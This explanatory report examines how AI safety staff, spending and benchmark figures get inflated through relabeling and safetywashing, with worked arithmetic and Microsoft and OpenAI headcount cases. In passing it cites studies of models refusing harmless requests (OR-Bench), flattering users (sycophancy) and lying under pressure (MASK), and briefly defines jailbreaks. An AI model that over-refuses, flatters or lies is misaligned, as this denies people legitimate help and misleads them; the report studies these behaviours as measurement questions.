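# Relabeled Work and Safetywashing in AI Safety Headcount and Spending Figures

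## What relabeling and safetywashing are, and how they inflate figures

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether a biased hiring decision or a system escaping human control. Companies that build AI, researchers who apply for grants, and governments all publish figures for the people, money and computing power ("compute") that go into the safety work they do or pay for. Whoever publishes such a figure usually also decides what to count, which leaves room for two related problems, relabeling and safetywashing.

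Relabeling means giving existing work a new name, such as "safety", without changing the work, which affects what gets counted. Safetywashing means presenting work or products as contributing more to AI safety than they do, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A company that moves its spam and fraud team under a "safety" heading and says so in a footnote has relabeled without safetywashing, because readers can subtract the team from the total. A company that mentions its twenty real safety researchers in every interview but ignores their advice is safetywashing, even though its headcount is accurate.

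### Where the words come from

The word "safetywashing" spread through *Safetywashing*, a short 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. The post modeled the word on "greenwashing", which means misleadingly making a company or its products look greener than they are. Its opening example is a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron, which supposedly spends little on upkeep and many millions on television advertisements about it. A footnote traces the spending claim to a book unfriendly to Chevron and allows that it may be misleading. The post argued that because alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was attracting more money and attention every year, more people had a reason to make their projects look like alignment work. Its one example from AI was a start-up that wanted to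 train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". The post's author guessed that the project did net harm, but had spoken to nobody at the company.

A similar post, *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023), followed on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. It added the example of "humanewashing", such as putting a sunny farm on a carton of factory-farmed eggs, and listed ways an AI company might overstate its concern for safety. The company might pick whichever approach to safety is convenient, or say "safety" when it means other qualities the public likes. It might also start a safety team, feature it in the press and give it little power. Because of that last tactic, even an accurate count of safety staff can mislead.

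Neither post can be credited with the first use of the term. A commenter on the 2022 post remembered hearing "safety-washing" often among AI ethics people in 2018, and the author replied that a search before writing had turned up little. The meaning has also changed since then. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to capability gains that pass for safety progress. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper on large language models, introduces the phrase as a new term for when current tests overestimate a model's safety. This report uses the broad sense given above.

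The comparison with greenwashing is useful up to a point. The 2022 post also discusses the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels. The sign probably does the environment a little good, and some of the people who put it up may sincerely care, but it also cuts the laundry bill. Safety work can likewise be real and mildly helpful, but also something the company wanted anyway for other reasons. The comparison fails on measurement. One reader objected under the 2023 post that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody agrees on the correct approach to AI safety, so "safety-washing" could become a way to attack people who favor a different approach. Vaintrob accepted that worry but doubted that the right answers on climate or animal welfare are so clear. The reader seems right that safety is harder to measure. It has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, so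 people count inputs such as staff and dollars, which are easy to rename.

### What economists know about relabeling

"Relabeling" has been studied more rigorously, in tax economics. Many governments give tax breaks for research and development (R&D), and a firm can qualify either by doing more R&D or by relabeling other expenses as R&D. Economists writing for VoxEU, a site for policy research, describe a Chinese program called InnoCom in which the incentive to relabel was unusually easy to see. Before 2008, a firm whose reported R&D exceeded 5% of its sales could have its corporate income tax rate cut from 33% to 15%. From 2008 the threshold depended on size: 3% for large firms, 4% for medium ones and 6% for small ones. Firms clustered at the thresholds, and the tax cut raised the R&D that large firms reported in 2012 by 31%.

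To find out how much of the increase was real, the economists examined administrative expenses, the wider category that includes R&D under Chinese accounting rules. Firms' other administrative costs fell right at the threshold, and there was no obvious reason for them to fall there if the firms were truly spending more on research. Chen et al., in the journal version of the research, separate the two kinds of expense in tax records and report the same drop in non-R&D costs. According to the VoxEU account, about 30% of the increase in reported R&D was relabeling, but productivity rose by 1.2%, so some of the new research was real.

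The 30% figure does not apply to AI safety, where no tax threshold sets the incentive and nobody has comparable records. The method is still useful, so when a safety figure jumps, it helps to check which other category of the organization's spending or headcount shrank at the same time.

### The units in a safety figure

Three distinctions do most of the work when reading these figures.

**Headcount** is the number of people who do the work, regardless of how much time they spend on it. **Full-time equivalent (FTE)** is the hours they spend on it divided by the hours a full-time person conventionally works in the same period. Ten researchers who each spend one day a week on safety have a headcount of 10 and an FTE of 2. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to counting R&D, calls for both figures. Counting only people whose main job is research would understate the effort,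 and counting everyone who spends any time on it would overstate it. The manual also caps each person at one FTE a year and recommends rechecking anyone below 0.1 FTE, or about 20 working days. It does not cover how to decide which of an AI company's researchers work on safety.

A **pledge** is a promised resource, and a **disbursement** is one that has been delivered. For example, a government might pledge $100 million over five years and have disbursed $15 million after two. OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20% of its compute to safety research was a pledge.

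In a safety share, the numerator is the safety work and the denominator is the total it is divided by. A company that uses 50 units of compute for safety can accurately report either 5% of its 1,000 units of total compute or 20% of the 250 units it uses for research.

### How a figure grows while the work stays the same

An invented company has 1,000 full-time staff. Twenty work only on safety, and another 50 are product engineers who each spend a tenth of their hours on safety reviews. Together they do 25 full-time equivalents (FTE) of safety work, or 2.5% of the company's total. Everyone's job stays the same in every row of the table below.

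| What the company does | Safety staff it reports | Total it divides by | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Counts only the full-time safety researchers | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Renames its 30-person spam and fraud team "safety" | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Widens its definition to take in 25 reliability engineers | 75 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Counts each of the 50 part-time reviewers as a whole person | 125 | 1,000 | 12.5% |
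| Divides by its 500 technical staff instead of all staff | 125 | 500 | 25% |

The first figure is too low and the last is ten times the true share, though the company could defend every step between them.

Renaming is the crudest step and can be detected by checking an old organization chart. A wider definition is harder to judge because the meaning of "safety" really has widened. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compare the newer meaning with the one used in safety engineering, which traditionally meant avoiding unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property and the environment. They see the concept spreading to new kinds of harm and to milder ones, such as lowered emotional wellbeing. The new kinds include biased outputs and damage to democracy, both of which the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) listed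 as safety concerns. A grant for fairness research could therefore enter a "safety" total without any change to the research plan.

Fearnley and Habli also classify extinction risk as a late addition to AI safety, which conflicts with the view that preventing human extinction is the field's true core and everything else is padding. There is no neutral original definition that auditors could use to correct a figure, so they have to state a definition and apply it to every figure.

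Part-time staff inflate a headcount, as the OECD manual anticipates, and a full-time-equivalent (FTE) figure fixes the problem if the company will give one. The choice of denominator can favor either a company or its critics. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column, compares 373 full-time safety staff at four leading AI developers with a total of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. Dividing by research staff alone would give a larger share, which would make the companies look better.

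The last way to inflate figures is to announce the same resource twice, which requires no false statement. Suppose the company announces 25 new safety jobs in spring, then a "50-job safety expansion" in autumn that includes the first 25. A reader who adds up the press releases gets 75 instead of 50. Two organizations can also double-count a shared employee if each counts that person in full. The OECD manual's cap of one FTE per person covers a professor who also consults for a company, but the cap only works if someone can see both organizations' records.

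### Who publishes these figures, and who relies on them

AI developers have the most varied reasons to want large safety figures. One is recruitment. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that the companies fear their own staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. Wiblin is an advocate for more outside pressure on the companies, but the incentive he describes is plausible. Another reason is to impress legislators and investors. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, says he thinks many of the industry's safety views are "very genuinely held". He adds that commercial considerations matter a great deal to firms that face cheaper rivals and want to raise money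 from the public.

Grant applicants have a simpler motive, since a funder with a safety budget pays for safety research. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the sources of safetywashing. Governments probably gain politically, because a minister who is asked what the government is doing about AI can point to a safety budget, and the answer sounds better if the budget is large. Fearnley and Habli observe that the boundaries of "safety" influence how funding is allocated and which regulation governments pursue, so a ministry has a stake in how the term is defined.

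Most people who rely on these figures cannot check them. A funder who believes that 125 people work on a problem when the true effort is 25 FTE may conclude that the field is crowded and send the money elsewhere. Legislators use the same numbers to decide whether voluntary effort is enough, and investors use them to judge how well a company manages its risks. Job seekers may have the most to lose personally. Vaintrob warns that misled people end up working for, or funding, projects they would have avoided if they had known more. Companies that already get credit for work labeled as safety also have less reason to pay for real safety work.

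### Why an inflated figure does not prove deceit

Some of this inflation is sincere. A researcher who finds the arguments for extinction risk weak, and who works on stopping a medical chatbot from giving dangerous advice, can honestly claim to be making AI safer in the ordinary sense. A funder who cares only about extinction risk may still have to subtract that work, but can do so without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Fearnley and Habli also see practical benefits in using "safety" broadly, because it prompts developers to consider more of the ways a system can do harm and to specify which ones they mean.

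Figures also understate safety work, particularly when outsiders compile them, and developers often complain of this. When the nonprofit SaferAI graded companies' risk management plans, Google DeepMind responded that the report left out some of its safety efforts, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). For the staff estimate in Mint, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai used LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic. Anthropic responded that safety was "not siloed into one function" and that the estimate materially understated the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI.

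Anthropic could well be right, because a search of job titles will miss safety work spread across many teams, as the example of the 50 part-time reviewers in the invented company shows. But Glass.ai also counted temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a bounty, so some of its errors raise the estimates. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said the estimates were too low. All three companies declined to supply staff numbers, both before the count and after seeing it.

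## Testing whether work labeled as safety is relabeled work

Because the companies will not say whom they count, an analyst usually has to start from the work itself, one team or project at a time. Four tests can help. The quickest takes an afternoon with old job advertisements, and the most demanding needs scores from dozens of AI models. A team can fail one test and still do real safety work, so recording all four results is more useful than stopping at the first failure.

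### Compare the work before and after the name changed

An analyst needs dated descriptions of the same team from before and after it was renamed. Archived web pages, organization charts, job advertisements and staff profiles often provide these. The analyst can then compare who is on the team, what work they do, whom they report to and which number their manager wants them to improve. If the people, daily work and target are the same, the company has relabeled the team. A matching drop in headcount or spending elsewhere is further evidence, as in the Chinese tax records.

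Research papers are rarely renamed, but a paper can count as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it, which Ren and colleagues call "safety by association." To test for this, an analyst can hide the author list and read what work the paper describes.

Comparing earlier and current descriptions of work can show only that the label changed while the work stayed the same. It doesn't help with work that was called safety from the start. If a company founds a "safety" team to do what its product engineers would have done the next year, there is no earlier description to find. Where there was an earlier label, that label may have been wrong. Fraud hurts people, so a company that moves its fraud team under "safety" may be correcting an undercount.

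### Ask whether the work would have happened anyway

The counterfactual test is whether the organization would have done the work for product, legal or commercial reasons even if nobody there cared about safety. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, so the evidence is indirect. It helps to know whether competitors that make no safety claims do the same work, whether customers' contracts or the law require it, and what happened to it the last time the budget shrank or a launch date approached. The best single clue is probably whether the work hurts the business, because a team that delays products or turns away paying customers is hard to explain as ordinary business.

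The test can be far too strict because it excludes safety work that a company would do anyway for commercial reasons. An aircraft maker would inspect its wings even without a regulator, since crashes would hurt sales, but its inspectors are still safety staff. Similarly, if an analyst excluded everything the law requires, a strictly regulated company would appear to do no safety work.

Whether to count the wing inspectors depends on what the reader wants to know. They belong in a count of how many people work on safety, but not in an estimate of how much a company's safety promises have added, which a funder or legislator might want.

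### Name the risk and the mechanism

The analyst next tries to identify the specific harm the work makes less likely, the people it would affect, how the work reduces the risk, and what measurement would show the improvement. Project plans, grant proposals and the opening pages of papers usually contain enough information to try this. "Making AI more trustworthy" provides none of these details. A complete answer would be "stopping an AI agent from leaking customers' medical records, by checking its outgoing messages, as measured by leaks per thousand tasks."

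The main weakness of this test is that a good writer can pass it with almost any project. Ren and colleagues show this by listing plausible arguments for and against counting various research areas as safety. One of these areas is adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a model fail. The argument for counting it is that humans are vulnerable to poison, and resisting poison wouldn't make them smarter, so robustness seems separate from intelligence. The argument against is that a robust model generalizes better to strange situations, and generalizing well is roughly what intelligence means. When the researchers measured the relationship, scores on some robustness tests closely tracked general ability, while scores on others did not.

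The test is also unfair to basic research, where many steps separate a result from any reduction in harm. Evaluators could ask what finding would persuade the team that its approach had failed, which would make the test easier for honest teams and harder to pass on fluency alone.

### Check whether the result is a by-product of capability

AI developers make their models more capable every few months, regardless of what their safety teams do. If a safety score rises with general ability, a company can train a bigger model and announce the higher score as safety progress. At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, Ren and colleagues presented a way to detect this in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks developers use to compare models.

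The researchers began with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark of general ability. The study used 12 such benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics), with separate tables for 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that no benchmark would dominate merely because its scores were more spread out.

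They then boil the 12 columns down to one capabilities score for each model. The tool for this is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If *B* is the rescaled table and *w* is the list of weights (the first principal component, scaled to length 1), the score of model *i* is

$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\,w_j$$

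A model of average ability scores 0. Among the published examples, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. This score, the first component of the 12 columns, explained 70.8% of their variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models.

The last step compares the capabilities score with each safety benchmark, after the researchers have turned the safety scores round where necessary so that higher always means safer. They use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how each list ranks the models. With *n* models and no ties,

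$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. If the safety ranking ran in exactly the opposite order, ρ would be −100%.

How high is high? Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

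| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
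| GCG | Resists computer-generated attack text | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The calibration figure is a correlation with MMLU accuracy alone. For base models it was 2.5%, the closest to zero of these results. Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis using training compute in place of the capabilities score, for the 21 chat models where they could obtain or estimate it, and found the same broad pattern.

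Sometimes the choice of scoring rule decides the outcome. Calibration means knowing how likely one is to be right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. The Brier score is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p<sub>c</sub>* is how often it is right when it states that confidence. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and always states 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the calibration part of the Brier score is zero for each, but the refinement part is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.0475 for the stronger one. A developer who used the Brier score to measure "calibration" could therefore report an 80% improvement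 that came entirely from accuracy. In the study, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with the 20.1% in the table for calibration error alone.

### How well the capability test has held up

The models in that study are old, but newer work partly confirms its findings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and kept 48 benchmarks after quality checks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. More capable models tended to do worse on the privacy and unsafe behavior tests, so nobody could use those tests to pass off capability as safety. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

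Desai and colleagues also devised a "relabeling test" for individual benchmarks. They take the average strength of a benchmark's correlations with the benchmarks of a rival concept and subtract the average for the concept it claims to measure. A positive result means the benchmark fits the rival concept better. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a popular bias test, had a result of 0.15 in favor of reasoning over bias, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. Many BBQ questions describe an ambiguous situation where the right answer is "not answerable," and a model that reasons badly gets these wrong just as a prejudiced one does. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, clearly fit the concept it claims to measure better.

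Format also affects how closely benchmarks correlate. Benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. A safety test in exam format may therefore correlate with capability tests partly because they are exams too.

The correlation between a safety test and general capability can depend heavily on how many models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined tests for AI agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' behavior and says which are unsafe. On the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores. On twenty models, the correlation was 0.16. When the researchers scored the same answers by balanced accuracy, which also gives credit for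 catching the unsafe records, the correlation was 0.71. A correlation from seven or eight models is therefore weak evidence for or against a charge of safetywashing.

There does not seem to be a single overall safety score to compare with the capabilities score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and needed three separate abilities to describe the results. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance.

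A commenter raised a more basic objection under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' forum post summarizing their 2024 study. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, so capability and safety scores can rise together without one causing the other. The commenter added that choosing models carefully could lower a correlation. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and might not last, but defended them as a practical starting point.

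OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's current flagship model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past its safeguards) much better than its predecessor did, and mentions new safety training techniques. Astra is also much more capable, so no one can tell from the two scores alone how much of the improvement came from the safety training and how much from greater capability.

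Better evidence comes from tests that hold capability constant. If a developer applies a safety technique to a model, and the safety score rises while the capabilities score doesn't change, the gain is not a by-product of greater capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general scaling would predict. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a related check on benchmarks, which is to change a model's simulated personality, confirm that its MMLU score has not moved, and see whether its safety score has. An analyst can ask a company for its results with and without a technique, though few outsiders will be able to produce them independently.

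### What a correlation cannot settle

Work on a property can still have value when the correlation is high, because a model that recognizes moral problems is better than one that misses them, however it learned to. But a high correlation suggests that the next, larger model would probably have improved anyway, so extra effort on that property adds less than the score implies.

The researchers' stated ideal is to find training methods that make safety rise automatically with capability. If a safety team invented such a method and every developer adopted it, safety scores would begin to correlate with capability, and the team's success would look like a by-product of capability gains. A low correlation also proves little on its own, since a benchmark with random scores would have one too.

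Benchmark results also can't be converted directly into staff or spending figures. The finding that around half of safety benchmarks track capability doesn't justify halving the estimate of a company's safety headcount, because three people might work on one benchmark and three hundred on another, and plenty of safety staff don't work on benchmarks at all. The 2024 study left out whole areas, such as transparency and the detection of hidden backdoors, because they had no well-established benchmarks. It also excluded "diagnostic" tests, which check whether a model has reached some capability threshold and are the daily work of many evaluation teams. The capability test can show that a particular result is weak evidence of safety work, but to correct a headcount or spending figure, an analyst still has to find out who produced the result and how much of their time it took.

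### Three cases

Companies do present reducing a chatbot's factual errors as safety work. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models produce, under "safety challenges". NBC Miami reported that the company's public "safety evaluations hub" also includes them, alongside jailbreaks and harmful content.

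Engineers were trying to make software answer questions correctly long before anyone called it safety, so the team's history may well include an older name for the work, such as "answer quality". The work also does badly on the counterfactual test, because customers want correct answers. Whether it has a named risk and a mechanism depends on the project. "Fewer mistakes" is too vague, but "stop the chatbot inventing drug doses by making it decline when unsure" is specific enough.

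The capability test gives different results for accuracy and honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found a correlation of 87.3% between training compute and general accuracy across 27 models. Honesty, meaning whether a model sticks to what it appears to believe when a prompt pressures it to lie, had a correlation of −59.9% with compute. Declining to guess is also different from knowing more. A table in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on short factual questions. The newer model gave wrong answers 26% of the time, against 75% for the older one, but it was also right slightly less often, 22% against 24%. It made fewer errors because it declined to answer 52% of the questions, while the older model declined 1%.

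A sensible count would include the people who work on honesty and on admitting ignorance, and leave out those who improve accuracy in general. If the same people do both, weighting them by percentage is better than counting them fully or not at all. Companies have the same problem when they divide up computing power, and Anthropic has a rule for work that serves safety and capability equally.

A weapons classifier is a separate program that reads what users ask and blocks requests for help with, say, a biological weapon. An analyst should first check that the company has not renamed its old content filter and counted everyone who ever worked on it. If the classifier is new, there is no earlier work to compare it with.

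Fear of lawsuits and bad headlines gives a company some commercial reason to build a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. But the classifier uses computing power on every request and will sometimes turn away a legitimate chemist, so a company indifferent to safety would probably build a weaker version or none. The risk is very clear, and so is how the classifier is meant to reduce it. The −87.5% in the table means that models know more about dangerous biology as they improve, so the problem grows unless someone works on it. Since a separate classifier doesn't remove any of that knowledge, the figure supports the need for the work but is not evidence that this classifier works.

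To assess a safety classifier, an analyst needs both the share of dangerous requests it blocks and the share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake. A single score can make a useless classifier look effective. Wang and colleagues point out that on R-Judge, where 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690 on the benchmark's main metric, above five of the 21 models they scored. If a classifier team has both numbers, nearly all of it belongs in the safety count.

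Suppose a company transfers 25 uptime engineers, who keep its service running, to a "safety" department, and their work stays the same. The before-and-after comparison would show that the work was relabeled. The counterfactual test would show it too, because the company would do this work anyway to avoid losing customers over repeated crashes.

The capability test does not catch this relabeling. A more capable model is no less likely to suffer a server failure, so preventing outages is not a by-product of capability, and an analyst who relied on that test alone would count all 25 engineers as safety staff. The decision depends on which risk the work reduces and how. If the chatbot writes marketing copy, an outage is a nuisance. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing AI that controls physical machines, makes a similar distinction by recording safety violations separately from timeouts and failed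 tasks. But if two of the 25 engineers maintain the monitor that shuts down a misbehaving AI agent, an outage there removes a protection, so the analyst should keep those two in the count and remove the other 23.

### The safety engineers' complaint

Some safety engineers would object to that last verdict, because reliability is part of the foundation of their field. Their larger complaint is that the AI safety field itself took its vocabulary from safety engineering and emptied it of meaning, as Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper hosted by the AI Now Institute, where both work. They call this "safety revisionism". Their main concern is military and other critical systems, where a misused word can help an unsafe product win approval.

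They write that engineers can judge safety only for a specific use and against a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. AI companies instead test general-purpose models on general tasks and draw conclusions about safety from the results.

The paper's best example is the "safety case", traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one defined environment. A public decision about tolerable risk first sets the threshold, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. At the strictest of the standard industrial levels, a protective function may fail no more than 0.01% of the times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by deriving targets from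 the safety case. They also object that other proposals rest on claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or giving a number. They see a similar loss of meaning in "red-teaming". In cybersecurity it means a staged attack to test whether an organization can detect and respond to a real one, but in AI it has come to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful.

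If they are right, a safety headcount needs a very different correction, one that removes much alignment research and adds back uptime engineers for systems that hospitals or power stations rely on.

They are largely right about claims of assurance. A company that says it has a "safety case" for a military product should be able to state the threshold, the setting and the evidence, and readers should discount the phrase if it cannot. But a headcount describes what people work on without certifying anything. A company's report that fifty people study deception in AI models can be accurate even if nobody yet knows how to set a threshold for deception.

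The older methods also fit some AI risks badly, because they work best when designers know what a system is for and can list the ways it might break. A general-purpose model has millions of users with different purposes, and someone can use it to plan an attack even when it works as built. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and should not be confused with system safety. That is a fair reason to report misuse prevention on its own line, but hardly a reason to leave it out. Their description of dangerous capabilities as speculative is now harder to defend. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, and outsiders can test that claim.

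The two traditions are less separate than the complaint implies. Khlaaf and Myers West allow that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations, and *EAST* tests AI in simulated machines using fault injection, the old engineering practice of deliberately breaking parts of a system to see what happens. Fearnley and Habli also find that "safety" has no neutral original definition in AI, which is a reason not to treat either tradition's definition as the correct one. Analysts can apply the engineers' strictness to the question about risk and mechanism. When a company says a project reduces some harm, they can also ask in what setting, down to what level, and who decided that the level was low enough.

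## Checking a company's safety headcount

Deciding which work counts as safety still leaves the problem of how many people do it. AI companies rarely give a number, and when one does, it tends to be a single sentence in a blog post. An outsider can check such a number in five steps:

1. Get the exact wording from the company's own page, because news reports often change it.
2. Find the date the figure describes and whom it includes.
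3. Separate full-time from part-time staff, and convert the total to full-time equivalents (FTE).
4. Build an independent count from public staff profiles and the author lists of papers.
5. Ask the company to explain the gap between the two counts.

Few companies publish enough for anyone to get past the second step. Microsoft once did, so its figures make a good worked example.

### What Microsoft's 350 people amount to

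Microsoft said in its May 2023 blog post *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* that it had "nearly 350 people working on responsible AI". It said 129 of them were "dedicated to it full time" and the rest had responsible AI duties as "a core part of their jobs". They worked in policy, engineering, research, sales and other functions.

Microsoft's 350 people work on responsible AI, and some of them do so only part-time, so it would be wrong to write "Microsoft has 350 people on AI safety" as if they all worked full-time on safety. "Reliability and safety" is one of six values in Microsoft's responsible AI program, alongside fairness, inclusiveness, transparency, accountability, and privacy and security.

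The part-timers are the easier problem. If there were 350 people in all, 221 of them were part-time, and the total depends on the average share of their time, *s*, that they gave to the work:

$$\text{FTE} = 129 + 221 \times s$$

If these employees spend 10% of their time on this work, the total is about 151 FTE, and at 50% it is about 240. Both percentages are assumptions because Microsoft didn't say how much time a "core part" of a job takes. The phrase suggests more than 10%, and at 25% the total would be 184. The low and high estimates differ by 89 FTE, more than two thirds the size of the full-time staff, entirely because the share of time is unknown.

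Descriptions of the part-time roles give little idea of how much time they take. Many of Microsoft's product groups have responsible AI "champions". Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a page about the company's internal IT projects, describes them as subject experts who review impact assessments and serve as contact points for teams developing AI. A champion who reviews assessments every week might spend a day or two a week on the role, but one who is only a contact point spends almost no time on it if nobody gets in touch.

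### How the figure grew and then disappeared

Microsoft said in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) that its "responsible AI community" grew from 350 to over 400 members in the second half of 2023, an increase of 16.6%, which implies about 408 people. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reports that more than half of the group worked on responsible AI full time and that the added members included existing employees as well as new hires.

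The full-time staff therefore grew by at least 75, from 129 to 204 or more, while the whole community grew by only about 58, so the part-time group must have shrunk. Microsoft probably moved some part-timers to full-time work, which fits its statement in the 2023 post that it needed to assign more people full time.

| | May 2023 | End of 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| People in total | about 350 | about 408 |
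| Full time | 129 | at least 204 |
| Part time | about 221 | at most 204 |
| FTE if part-timers give 10% | 151 | at least 224 |
| FTE if part-timers give 50% | 240 | at least 306 |

If the definition stayed the same and part-timers gave the same share of their time at both dates, the FTE rose by at least 28%, well above the 16.6% that Microsoft advertised, so the published headcount may understate the growth. But the real growth could be smaller if some of the "existing employees" were already doing the same work under a different heading. Others may have taken on new duties when they joined, and only a comparison of their jobs before and after would distinguish the two groups.

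The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, soon criticized the figure in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024). It assumed about 300 full-time equivalents and divided by 7,133, an estimate of Microsoft's AI employees in March 2023, to get at most 4% of the AI workforce. The 300 is reasonable, but the percentage is unreliable because the numerator includes people in sales and policy, who may not be "AI employees", and describes a date nine months later than the denominator.

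The group's better point was about what the 400 people were doing. It found that Microsoft's responsible AI work included helping natural scientists generate hypotheses, studying when code suggestions are most useful to programmers, and prototyping an Excel add-in that helps users assess AI-generated code. It thought some of this sounded more like "market research" than safety research. The first two examples would probably fail most of the tests for relabeled work. The add-in is more plausibly safety work, because people who can spot errors in AI-written code are less likely to run something harmful.

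Its other evidence is weaker. The group searched the 2024 report for words such as "catastrophe", "weapon" and "nuclear", and found none. But that search would miss Microsoft's statement in the report that outside testers would examine its most capable models for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks.

The governance chapter of Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) no longer gives a staff total. It describes the community by role, including executives, division leads, champions, researchers, engineers and a red team. The governance chapter of the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) has a similar description and also gives no total. "Over 400", for the end of 2023, therefore appears to be the company's latest public headcount.

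The 2026 report does give figures for activity. Microsoft's experts handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases before release between July 2025 and June 2026, along with more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, up from 67 the year before. To convert these counts to staff numbers, an analyst needs to know how long each review takes. At 200 working days a year, 2,500 cases would take 12.5 FTE if each took one day, and 62.5 FTE if each took five. Microsoft also reported that 99% of employees had completed conduct training that covers responsible AI, but this adds almost nothing to a safety headcount.

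### Why a count needs a date

A headcount from the end of 2023 may be badly out of date. One group of safety staff at OpenAI shrank by almost half within months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), future systems able to do most of the valuable work humans do, and that about 16 of them were left by late August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Anyone who quoted the older figure that autumn would have overstated the group's size by nearly a factor of two.

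The 16 isn't a proper headcount either, because it counts only the people from an original group who were still there and leaves out anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime. It also covers only one kind of safety work, and Goldman notes that other employees worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models. After OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI far more capable than people, some of the remaining staff continued similar projects on other teams, so a count based on team names would miss them.

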